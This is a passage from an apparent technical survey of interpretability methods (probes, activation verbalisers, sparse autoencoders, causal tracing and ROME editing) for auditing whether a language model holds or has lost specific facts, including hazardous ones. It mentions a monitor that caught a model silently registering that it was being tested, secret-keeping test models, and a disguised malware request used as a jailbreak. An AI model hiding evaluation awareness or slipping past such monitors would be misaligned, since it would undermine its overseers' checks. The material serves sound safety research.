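Probes that judge proposed answers can come closer to showing which individual facts a model holds. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was right, using ten datasets and four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. On trivia questions, a probe that read the hidden state at the answer itself scored 0.85 for Mistral 7B Instruct, versus 0.75 for the best method based on output probabilities. The researchers then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to select one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions where the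 model usually answered wrongly or gave no consistent answer.

When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, it rarely did better than output probabilities, except where the tasks needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. A probe trained on film trivia might work for questions about toxins, since both involve recall, but an auditor would have to test this.

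Detecting a model's errors also shows less about what it knows than identifying the right answers does. As Gekhman and colleagues point out, a probe may succeed by picking up a model's uncertainty, and a model that has information against one answer doesn't necessarily know the right one. Their probe had to rank all the plausible answers to the same question. They trained it mostly on questions the model could already answer, pairing a correct answer sampled from the model with a wrong one. With a less selective training set, the probe might have learned which questions the model could answer instead of which answers were right.

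This experiment found 40% more knowledge inside models than in their output probabilities. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, so the researchers added the correct answer by hand. In the Volvo example, Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. It never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked that answer first. The probe probably wasn't just ranking answers by how likely the model was to generate them, because that would have pushed "Volvo Buses" down the ranking.

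The amount of hidden knowledge ranged from 14% in Llama 3 8B to 57% in Gemma. Much of the variation came from one of the output-based scores, which uses the probability that the model labels a proposed answer as correct. This score beat the other output-based scores in every test and did especially well in Llama.

Both studies are fairly old (Orgad and colleagues published in October 2024, Gekhman and colleagues in March 2025) and used small models. Some later work has similar results. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found that probes consistently chose the right option more often than the models. Calderon and colleagues tested much stronger models in 2026, without using probes, and attributed most failures on Wikipedia facts to problems with recall.

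*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) disputes how hidden this knowledge is. A model that checks statements may say "yes" far too often and still give "yes" a higher probability for true statements than for false ones. Ranking statements by the margin between "yes" and "no" scored 0.887–0.980 without any probe. Adding a probe improved the score by 0.076 in a model with 0.6 billion weights, but by only 0.008 in one with 8 billion. When the models generated answers, a simple predictor using ten surface features of the answer text matched or beat the probes on new kinds of data.

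These results don't fully contradict Gekhman and colleagues, whose probe outperformed a very similar output-based score on obscure facts. An auditor may not care much whether the knowledge shows up in hidden states or output probabilities, because the model has it either way. The finding about surface features is more worrying, because it means a probe could seem to detect a fact when it is responding to how correct answers tend to look.

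### Turning activations into text

A probe can only test for what its designers chose. Newer tools use a second language model to describe a hidden state in words, so an auditor can ask open questions about it. In Patchscopes, researchers insert a hidden state from the examined model into the second model, often a copy of the first, as it processes a prompt for a description. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains the second model to answer questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025), by Karvonen and colleagues, builds on this training.

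Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, took a different approach at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models that start as copies of the examined one:

$$\mathbf{h} \;\longrightarrow\; \text{description} \;\longrightarrow\; \hat{\mathbf{h}}$$

One copy turns the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ into a description. The other receives only the description and produces a reconstruction, $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$. Training rewards descriptions that bring $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ closer to $\mathbf{h}$. Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although its replies didn't mention this.

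Researchers often evaluate these tools with planted secrets, because they then know what a tool should find. In the most common version, developed by Cywiński and colleagues, they train a model to give hints about one word without writing it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) uses twenty copies of a model, each with its own secret word. The researchers give each copy a message that should make it represent the word internally, then pass its activations to the oracle and ask what the word is.

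*Activation Oracles* reports that its oracle outperformed every earlier tool with access to the model's internals on all three secret-keeping tests. On two of them, the oracle also matched or beat the best methods that use only the model's inputs and outputs, such as starting the model's reply with "My secret is". On the third, one of these simpler methods did better.

Passing such a test can be fairly easy. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), another model reads the NLA's description and makes three guesses, and the NLA passes if any guess is right. An auditor who didn't already know the secret would have three candidates. The secrets are also ordinary words that the describing model knows, and the prompt is designed to activate them. Technical facts about a rare toxin might be much harder to read.

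The tools can also fail silently. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* found that 14% of outputs were empty for one of its oracles, which was based on Qwen3.6-27B. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training can give an oracle a blind spot for the concept it should reveal. If the describing model was trained to avoid hazardous topics, it could plausibly have blind spots for toxins or malware.

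### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A model that describes another model's hidden states has knowledge of its own, so a correct fact about an entity in its description may have come from either model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran several experiments to distinguish these two sources.

The researchers began with questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. LIT answered 64% correctly using activations from Llama 3.1 8B, and Patchscopes 38%. But Llama also averaged 64% when it read the original text and the question, without any activations. The researchers then trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and Llama again averaged 64% when it read these reconstructions instead of the original. A describing model could therefore do well by working out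 what the examined model was reading and answering from its own knowledge.

Li and colleagues trained a model on biographies of invented people. In one version, the people's attributes fitted stereotypes associated with their names, and LIT gave the right country 72% of the time. This fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, which suggests that LIT's correct answers had mostly been based on the names.

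In the most revealing version, the researchers invented both the people and their attributes, and varied which of the two models had learned the facts. The table gives each tool's accuracy, averaged over six attributes.

| Examined model learned the facts | Describing model learned the facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 35% | 24% |
| No | Yes | 37% | 27% |

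The tools found nothing when only the examined model had the facts. When only the describing model had them, a faithful tool would have scored zero, but these tools did slightly better than when both models had them. Guessing explains some of the success, because the describing model had learned a version of the facts in which each attribute had at most ten possible values. In this setting, a correct description would give an auditor no evidence that the examined model held the fact, since correct descriptions were about as common when that model lacked the fact as when it held it.

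A linear probe contains no information about people or countries before it is trained, so it avoids this problem. Li and colleagues trained one on 80% of the invented people and tested it on the rest. It averaged only 25%, even though the model had learned the facts. A low probe score would therefore be weak evidence that a model lacks a fact, at least with this little training data.

These experiments used models with about 8 billion weights and tools that predate Activation Oracles and NLAs. An NLA's describing model also starts as a copy of the examined model, so at first both contain the same knowledge. This helps less if the developer later removes knowledge from the examined model, because an NLA made from the earlier version may still contain it.

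NLA training also doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions, which is a further weakness. Anthropic's plain-language introduction to the method, *natural language autoencoders*, explains that nobody knows in advance what an activation encodes, so researchers can't check a description directly and instead check how well the activation can be reconstructed from it. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. For example, if the two copies consistently used the name of one toxin for another, the reconstruction would be accurate, but an auditor would read the wrong name.

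Some evidence supports this concern. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a possible check, which compares how well the original reconstructor and an independent one can use the same description. If only the original can use it, the two copies may have developed a private code. The paper also judges each claim in a description separately, which is useful to an auditor who cares about one fact.

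Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find that descriptions became more informative during training, and they used other methods to check their main examples. In Anthropic's latest assessment, *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving tractable and that the company already runs monitors based on such tools, but doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Monitoring also differs from verifying facts, because a monitor can be useful if it flags suspicious behaviour for someone to investigate, whereas an auditor may need to rely on a single reading about one toxin.

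### From a positive reading to confirmation

A positive reading from a probe is convincing if the probe was trained without the fact, clearly outperforms a predictor that uses only the prompt, and falls to chance on a comparable model that lacks the fact. The reading must also concern the fact in question. For example, a high KEEN score, even if perfectly accurate, would not confirm that a model knows how stable a toxin is.

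A text description needs more support, because the describing model can supply facts itself. The auditor could test whether the describing model already knows the fact, or repeat the reading on a model that doesn't know it. If the auditor can do neither, a correct description is better treated as a lead to follow up.

An auditor can follow up a probe reading by testing the model's own answers. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a test that gives a model only the first token of the correct answer and has it produce the rest. For comparison, the researchers also supply the first tokens of wrong answers that are of the same type and were equally probable beforehand. If the model completes the correct answer and the rest is too specific to guess, the knowledge must have come from the model, and the auditor no longer has to trust a probe. A model that is withholding the answer might still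 fail, so a failure wouldn't invalidate a well-controlled positive probe reading.

Comparing a model with one that lacks the facts is especially difficult for dangerous entities. The best-controlled experiments used invented people or planted words, so the researchers could decide which models learned the facts. For a real toxin, an auditor would need a similar model whose training data never included the fact, and would have to be sure of its absence.

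## What follows when no feature fires?

Suppose an auditor gives a model the name of a toxin, and none of the features that fire has anything to do with that toxin. The model may know nothing about it, but the silence could also have other causes:

- The dictionary has no feature for the toxin.
- Several features share the concept, or a more specific feature has taken it over.
- The information is at another layer or another position in the text.
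- A suitable feature fired, but its label is wrong.
- The information is in the part of the hidden state that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.
- The model holds the knowledge in a form that no feature captures.

Researchers have found examples of most of these with harmless material, and some appear to be common.

### How many known things have a feature?

Templeton and colleagues made the most direct measurement in a study of dictionary completeness. To check whether a dictionary had a feature for Richard Feynman, they gave Claude 3 Sonnet the phrase "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet described what each feature fires on, and a person judged whether any description singled out Feynman. A description of mid-20th-century physicists, "especially" Feynman, was barely specific enough to count, and one with "such as"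 in place of "especially" was not.

Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had no feature for roughly 40% of them, which suggests a false-negative rate of about 40%. Even if such features never fired by mistake, an auditor who initially saw a 50% chance that the model knew an entity, and then found no feature for it, should still see a 29% chance. If the auditor started at 95%, the chance would still be 88%.

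London boroughs are probably an easy case, because they appear in text more often than most technical names. To measure the effect of frequency, the researchers tested 100–200 items in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a feature, while rare ones did not.

The cut-off depended on how many features were alive, meaning that they fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. In a dictionary with $N$ live features, an item had a 50% chance of having a feature if it appeared slightly less than once every $N$ tokens. This relationship was similar across the four categories.

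| Dictionary size | Dead features | Live features | Roughly how often an item must appear for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | Once per 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | Once per 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | Once per 12 million tokens |

Making the dictionary eight times larger, from 4 million to 34 million features, therefore only about quadrupled the number of live features. By the same rule, an entity that appears once in a billion tokens would need roughly a billion live features, more than 80 times as many as the largest dictionary had. Templeton and colleagues thought finding all of Sonnet's features with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model.

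The text used to train the SAE may matter as much as the text used to train the model. The researchers couldn't separate the two effects because the two sets of text were very similar. The sets might differ for dangerous entities. If a developer trained an SAE on text without documents about certain pathogens, the SAE might lack features for them even though the model had learned about them.

Chance could also affect which features a dictionary contains, since SAE training starts from random numbers. The completeness study used only one dictionary of each size, so it can't show whether a second run would have produced features for the same boroughs.

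A dictionary that has no feature for an entity can still represent it through a combination of other features. In Templeton and colleagues' example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Features for a toxin's chemical family and natural source might also identify the toxin, although an auditor searching for its name would find nothing.

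### When a more specific feature takes over

A dictionary can have the right feature and still give a false negative. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studies features that seem to track a general concept but fail to fire on some clear examples of it. In these cases, which the paper calls absorption, a more specific feature fires instead and also represents the general concept.

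Absorption follows from the penalty on total firing in SAE training. Suppose the hidden state for the word "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1: $\mathbf{d}_S$ for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{d}_{\text{short}}$ for the word itself. An SAE can reconstruct it with two features or with one:

$$\underbrace{1\cdot\mathbf{d}_S + 1\cdot\mathbf{d}_{\text{short}}}_{\text{two features, total firing } 2} \;=\; \underbrace{\sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{d}_S+\mathbf{d}_{\text{short}}}{\sqrt{2}}}_{\text{one feature, total firing } \approx 1.41}$$

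Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a smaller penalty, so the SAE tends to learn a "short" feature that also encodes the first letter and a "starts with S" feature that stays off for "short".

Chanin and colleagues first showed this with artificial data made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the SAE's version of the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present.

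They then found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One of its features fires on most words that begin with S but not on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a linear probe can read its first letter from the hidden state. Instead, a feature for "short" fires. This feature points only about a fifth as far in the first-letter direction as the main feature, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching off the "short" feature greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct first letter. After they removed the feature's first-letter component, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

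This is fairly strong evidence that a model can use a piece of information even when the feature that seems to represent it does not fire. The information is very simple, though, and nobody has measured how often absorption affects features for toxins or malware.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer features firing at once. A wider SAE may therefore cover more entities but have less reliable general features. The researchers think they probably underestimated how common absorption is, because they counted only cases where the main feature did not fire at all and a single other feature clearly replaced it. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, added a measure of partial absorption after manual checks found cases that the original measure had missed.

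A general "toxins" feature could mislead an auditor because it might fire on most toxins but not on a notorious one that has its own feature. Checking every feature that fired would solve the problem if the specific feature were labeled accurately.

A concept can also split into several features. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. Sometimes no general feature remains. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" feature that breaks up into features for commas, full stops and question marks. Anthropic's researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature fired on all twelve. If a toxin feature found in one context doesn't fire in another, a neighbouring feature may have fired instead.

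### The wrong place, the wrong language or the wrong label

An SAE reads hidden states at one point in the model. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs only on Sonnet's middle layer. They suspect that large models spread many features across several layers, which would make those features hard to find in any single layer.

The position where a model holds information also depends on the layer. In the earlier layers of Gemma 2 2B, a word's first letter is available at the word itself. Chanin and colleagues found that after layer 17, attention heads have copied this information to the end of the prompt, where the model uses it, and changing the hidden state at the original word has little effect.

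Lindsey and colleagues studied a rhyming couplet by Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the first line ended with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" fired on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing these features at the line break changed the final word, while the same change at other positions had no effect. An auditor who checked for the features only on the words themselves would have missed their activity at the line break.

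Researchers found features for words the model planned to use in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the dictionary may have lacked features for the planned words, or the model may not have planned those lines. The researchers couldn't tell which explanation was correct.

Whether a feature fires can also depend on the language of the text. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fires on several languages, but not all features do. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B that detects the phrase "living room". It scored 0.99 on English text, where 0.5 is guessing, but only 0.64 on the same task in French, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. This suggests an auditor should be wary of testing a toxin under its English name alone.

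An auditor may also miss a feature that fires correctly, because its label is misleading. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified Italian places with a score of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Searching the labels for "Italy" would have missed it. Testing the feature on examples of Italian and other places showed what it responds to, but an auditor would have to do this for many candidate features.

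It is hard to know how common such failures are. Templeton and colleagues point out that it is difficult to generate an unbiased sample of texts about a concept, and that a feature may represent something narrower than its label suggests, in which case it should not fire on some of those texts.

### What the dictionary leaves out

Even a dictionary with excellent labels leaves part of the hidden state unexplained, up to 35% of the variance in Sonnet's case. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this remainder in two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B. They divided each hidden state into three parts:

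$$\mathbf{x} = \underbrace{\hat{\mathbf{x}}}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{B}\mathbf{x}}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{n}(\mathbf{x})}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

Here $\mathbf{B}$ is the matrix that best predicts the SAE's error from the original hidden state, and $\mathbf{n}(\mathbf{x})$ is the remaining error. The linear part accounted for about half of the error, ranging from 15% to 72% between SAEs. Such predictable errors suggest that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large regions of activation space.

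The linear part seems to contain most of the features that a larger dictionary would learn. The nonlinear part is more worrying for an auditor who hopes larger dictionaries will solve the problem, because in the middle layers it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of features firing at once didn't change. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so if a dictionary reconstructs a toxin's name poorly, a larger one may well do so too.

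The model uses some of what an SAE's reconstructions leave out. When researchers replace its hidden states with those reconstructions, it predicts text less accurately. Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear error contributed to this in proportion to its size, so the error isn't just noise with no effect on the model's predictions. Their results don't show what information the error contains, or whether any of it concerns facts about entities.

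A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data from features they had chosen. Three of the four leading SAE designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of these features, despite explaining around 71% of the variance. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, but the result makes explained variance a poor measure of how much an auditor would miss.

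The maps of Claude 3.5 Haiku have the same gap. Lindsey and colleagues add error terms for the difference between the model's real activations and those of their approximate copy, but nobody can interpret these terms. They are probably one reason most of the maps were unsatisfying.

In an extreme case, Anthropic's researchers asked Haiku to write malware, disguising the request with scrambled letters and capitals. Haiku refused, but almost everything the map showed for the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had detected the dangerous content and refused. The features may have failed because scrambled text is unlike most of the text used to train them, but people trying to get around a model's safeguards often disguise their requests.

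The maps may also omit intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the type of network that Lindsey and colleagues used to build their copy. In a small logical model whose workings the researchers knew, the copy gave the right outputs but replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. The penalty on firing encouraged this, as it does absorption. The evidence from real language models is preliminary. If the same thing happens there, a model could use its knowledge of an entity partway through a calculation without the map showing a feature for that entity.

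### Do simpler probes find more?

If information is missing from the features but present in the hidden state, a probe trained on the hidden state might find it. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes trained on SAE features with probes trained on hidden states. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline appeared on the front page. For the SAE, they trained a probe on the features that differed most between the two answers. For the hidden states, they trained five kinds of probe.

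The SAE probes outperformed the alternatives on only 2.2% of the datasets. On average, they gave no advantage when training examples were scarce, when one answer was much more common, or when some labels were wrong, although the researchers had expected features to help most in these difficult conditions. The SAE probes often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

SAE probes beat the simpler probes on 19.6% of the datasets tested when they could use features from every token in the prompt instead of only the last one. The figure fell to 8.7% when the researchers gave the simpler probes access to every token as well.

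Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They used SAEs and linear probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, and tested them on different kinds of requests from those used in training. The SAEs did worse than the linear probes. Because of this and related work, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

These results are partly expected, because a probe that reads only features starts at a disadvantage. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that a reconstruction contains less information than the original hidden state. They also describe a larger comparison by Wu and others, in which four simpler methods detected 500 concepts better than an SAE did. One of those methods was asking a language model whether the concept appeared in the text.

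Newer SAEs might do better. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight improvement that wasn't statistically significant. Peng and colleagues cite more recent work in which SAEs have been competitive at detecting or controlling known concepts, especially after accounting for cost.

Features do have one advantage, which is that the SAE can be trained without labeled examples. Templeton and colleagues tried to replace several of their features with directions calculated from the same few examples they had used to find the features. They couldn't interpret those directions, most of which didn't steer the model as expected. Kantamneni and colleagues measured accuracy instead and found no average benefit from SAEs, even with very few examples.

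The comparisons mean that a missing feature is a weak reason for an auditor to stop looking. A probe on the same hidden state may still detect the knowledge, although probes can miss it too, particularly after unlearning. Most of the 113 tasks concerned properties of a text, and none tested whether a model held technical facts about a dangerous entity, so the probes' advantage could be larger or smaller for such facts.

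### Does everything a model knows have a feature?

Templeton and colleagues found no features for some London boroughs and concluded that Sonnet contained many more features than they had found. Sonnet may instead have no feature for some of those boroughs.

Their conclusion is most natural under what is sometimes called the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that a model represents everything it uses as directions in activation space, and that each direction stands for one concept a person could understand. If so, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the model completely, and an auditor could in principle search it for dangerous entries. Successful probes and steering experiments support the weak version, which says only that models represent many concepts as directions, but they don't establish the strong one.

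Some representations don't seem to fit a single direction. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found circular representations, which a single direction can't capture, in Mistral and Llama models. Other researchers have found "onion-like" representations in small networks of a different type.

Finding more features in a larger dictionary also doesn't prove that the model itself uses them as separate units. Suppose a model has three features for colours and three for shapes. A large dictionary might instead learn nine features, one for each coloured shape. In the extreme, it could have a separate feature for every text in its training data. Features for people may combine simpler features in a similar way. Chanin and colleagues describe an experiment by Bussmann and others that broke an "Einstein" feature down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

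A deeper objection is that knowledge can be tacit. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can know something through the way it behaves, without storing a representation of it. A chess program might always move its knights legally without storing the rule, because the rule is implicit in many smaller computations. Sonnet might similarly be able to list the boroughs without a separate direction for each one, in which case no dictionary could supply the missing features.

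This objection seems weaker for facts about entities than for skills such as chess. When a model states a fact, its activations must carry enough information to produce the words, so there should be something to detect at that moment. But the information may not be in the activations when the model only processes the entity's name. It could remain implicit in the weights until a question requires it, and even then it might be spread over many features or lie in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

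If the strong hypothesis is true, an auditor who finds no feature can reasonably ask for a larger or better dictionary. If it is false, even the largest dictionary will miss some knowledge. Examining individual neurons instead of features would avoid the need for a dictionary, but tacit knowledge might have no neuron of its own either. Existing experiments don't show whether the hypothesis is true, and Templeton and colleagues themselves say that the theory behind features hasn't had much testing.

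### Discovery is easier than checking

Peng and colleagues defend SAEs by distinguishing two uses. In most of the disappointing results, researchers specified a concept in advance and then tried to detect it, steer with it or remove it. In the more successful work, they used SAEs to find concepts they hadn't specified, such as what predicts whether readers click on a headline, or what a model represents while it does addition. Ordinary probes can't easily do this, because someone has to decide what each probe should detect.

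For example, Lindsey and colleagues could identify the model's candidate words from its features, so they didn't need to guess "rabbit" in advance.

The advantage isn't always large. Kantamneni and colleagues found errors in a well-known dataset through a feature that fires on ungrammatical sentences. When three language models labeled a sample of 1,000 sentences by vote, about a quarter of the results differed from the dataset's labels. But the researchers later found that a simple probe trained on the faulty labels would have revealed the same problem.

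SAEs have done worst on tasks where the concept is specified in advance, as it is when an auditor asks about a particular toxin. They may be more useful to an auditor who doesn't yet know which toxins to ask about. The features that fire on a collection of toxicology papers could reveal an entity missing from the auditor's list, and further tests could then establish what the model knows about it.

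Discovery can succeed even if most features are missing, since each one found is still informative, but checking that a model lacks some knowledge requires nearly all of them. Lindsey and colleagues make a similar point about safety audits in general. They say their methods might catch a problem by luck but would very likely miss important ones, and that finding nothing would justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous.

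## Does locating a fact make it possible to confirm its removal?

Searching a whole model for a fact is slow, and failing to find it is only weak evidence that it's absent. Confirming removal would be much easier if each fact were stored in a known place, because an auditor could check that place before and after an attempted removal. Researchers have methods for finding such places and changing the weights there, but they have mostly tested them on harmless facts, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle.

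### Tracing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing, which damages a model's information about an entity and then looks for internal states that can repair the answer. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. To trace the Space Needle fact, they run the model three times on the words "The Space Needle is in downtown":

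1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record its hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the Space Needle's name before the first layer. The model now has poor information about the subject and will probably predict something else.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one hidden state from the clean run, then let the model finish.

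If restoring a hidden state brings "Seattle" back, that state carries information the model uses to answer. Its indirect effect is

$$\text{IE} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one state restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise}).$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the entity's name, regained 8.7 of those points. Restoring states at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, which was unsurprising because the model produces its answer there.

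Each layer consists mainly of attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately and contains the layer's neurons. Restoring an MLP's contribution at the last token of the name regained up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve an entity's properties as the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention then copies these properties to the end of the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues later found attention heads in Gemma that do this copying.

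### Rewriting it with ROME

To test this idea, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats part of one MLP as a memory. The activations of the MLP's neurons form a key, $\mathbf{k}$, and a weight matrix $W$ turns that key into a value, $W\mathbf{k}$, which the MLP adds to the hidden state. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris takes three steps.

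The first is to find the key for the Space Needle. The researchers run the model on short texts that end with the name and average the neurons' activations at its last token, which gives $\mathbf{k}_*$. Next, they search for a value $\mathbf{v}_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it at that token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the originals, so that the model doesn't lose track of what kind of thing the Space Needle is. Finally, they change the matrix:

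$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(\mathbf{v}_* - W\mathbf{k}_*)\,(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*)^{\top}\mathbf{k}_*}$$

The matrix $C$ describes how keys vary across Wikipedia text and helps limit the edit's effect on other entities. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $\mathbf{k}_*$ gives exactly $\mathbf{v}_*$, so the MLP now returns the Paris value whenever it receives the Space Needle's key.

The edit cancels what this one matrix used to return for the Space Needle. It changes no other matrix and involves no search for information about Seattle elsewhere in the model.

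ROME worked very well by the usual measures. Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in essentially every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. After they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. But these scores measure only whether the new answer is more probable than the old one, which can be true even if the model still holds the original fact.

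Edits generalised best when made in the middle layers and at the last token of the name, where tracing had also found the strongest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood where and how models store facts.

### Tracing barely predicts where an edit will work

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, noticed that this agreement held on average but often not for individual facts. When they traced 652 facts that GPT-J (6 billion weights) completed correctly, many seemed to be stored in layers 1–3 or 16–20, although ROME and a related method successfully edit facts in layers 4–9.

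They therefore compared tracing and editing one fact at a time. For each fact, they applied ROME separately at nine layers spread through the model and measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability each edit achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{new answer}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}$$

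If it helps to edit a fact where the model stores it, the rewrite score should be higher at layers with a strong tracing effect. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse on facts that tracing had located there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

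Hase and colleagues found much the same with other measures of success, a second dataset, a second model and three more editing methods. Those checks help address a weakness in these figures, which may make tracing look worse than it is. ROME succeeded at almost every layer, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

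They also tried other goals. One, closer to an auditor's concern, was to erase a fact by making the correct answer as improbable as possible, rather than to insert a false answer. Across all the goals and methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing explained at most another 3.2%. Tracing explained the most in an artificial task that copied its design, where an edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the entity's name.

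The likely reason is that tracing finds the hidden states that carry a fact while the model answers normally, whereas editing requires a place where changing the weights can alter the answer. There may be many such places. Information builds up over successive layers, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Hase and colleagues suggest, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

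A successful edit therefore gives an auditor poor evidence of where the fact was, and even poorer evidence that it is gone. The experiments used short prompts and models that are now old and very small, so the relationship could differ in current models. Tracing may still be a good guide to how a model recalls a fact, and Hase and colleagues don't dispute that use.

Causal tracing is also hard to use for checking a removal. It measures whether restoring a state brings back the correct answer, so the model must give that answer in the clean run. After an edit changes the model's answer from "Seattle" to "Paris", the clean run no longer produces "Seattle". The trace would probably be flat whether the edit had erased the original fact or only overridden it.

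*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which standard brain-scan analysis seemed to find social emotions in a dead fish. When a trace appears to locate a fact about a toxin, an auditor should therefore run the same analysis on a control model that doesn't contain that fact.

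### What an edit leaves behind

Even when an edit changes the intended answer, it often leaves closely related knowledge unchanged. Meng and colleagues noted that ROME edits a fact in only one direction. GPT stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, tested whether edited models can recall a new fact in reverse, using nine editing methods and five models. In one example, an edit makes Paris the capital of England, and the test then asks for the capital of England, which a consistent model would say is Paris. With AlphaEdit, one of the strongest methods, Llama 3 8B recalled 98.45% of the new facts in the edited direction but only 0.88% in reverse. Reverse recall rose to 51.78% with a method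 that puts the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights.

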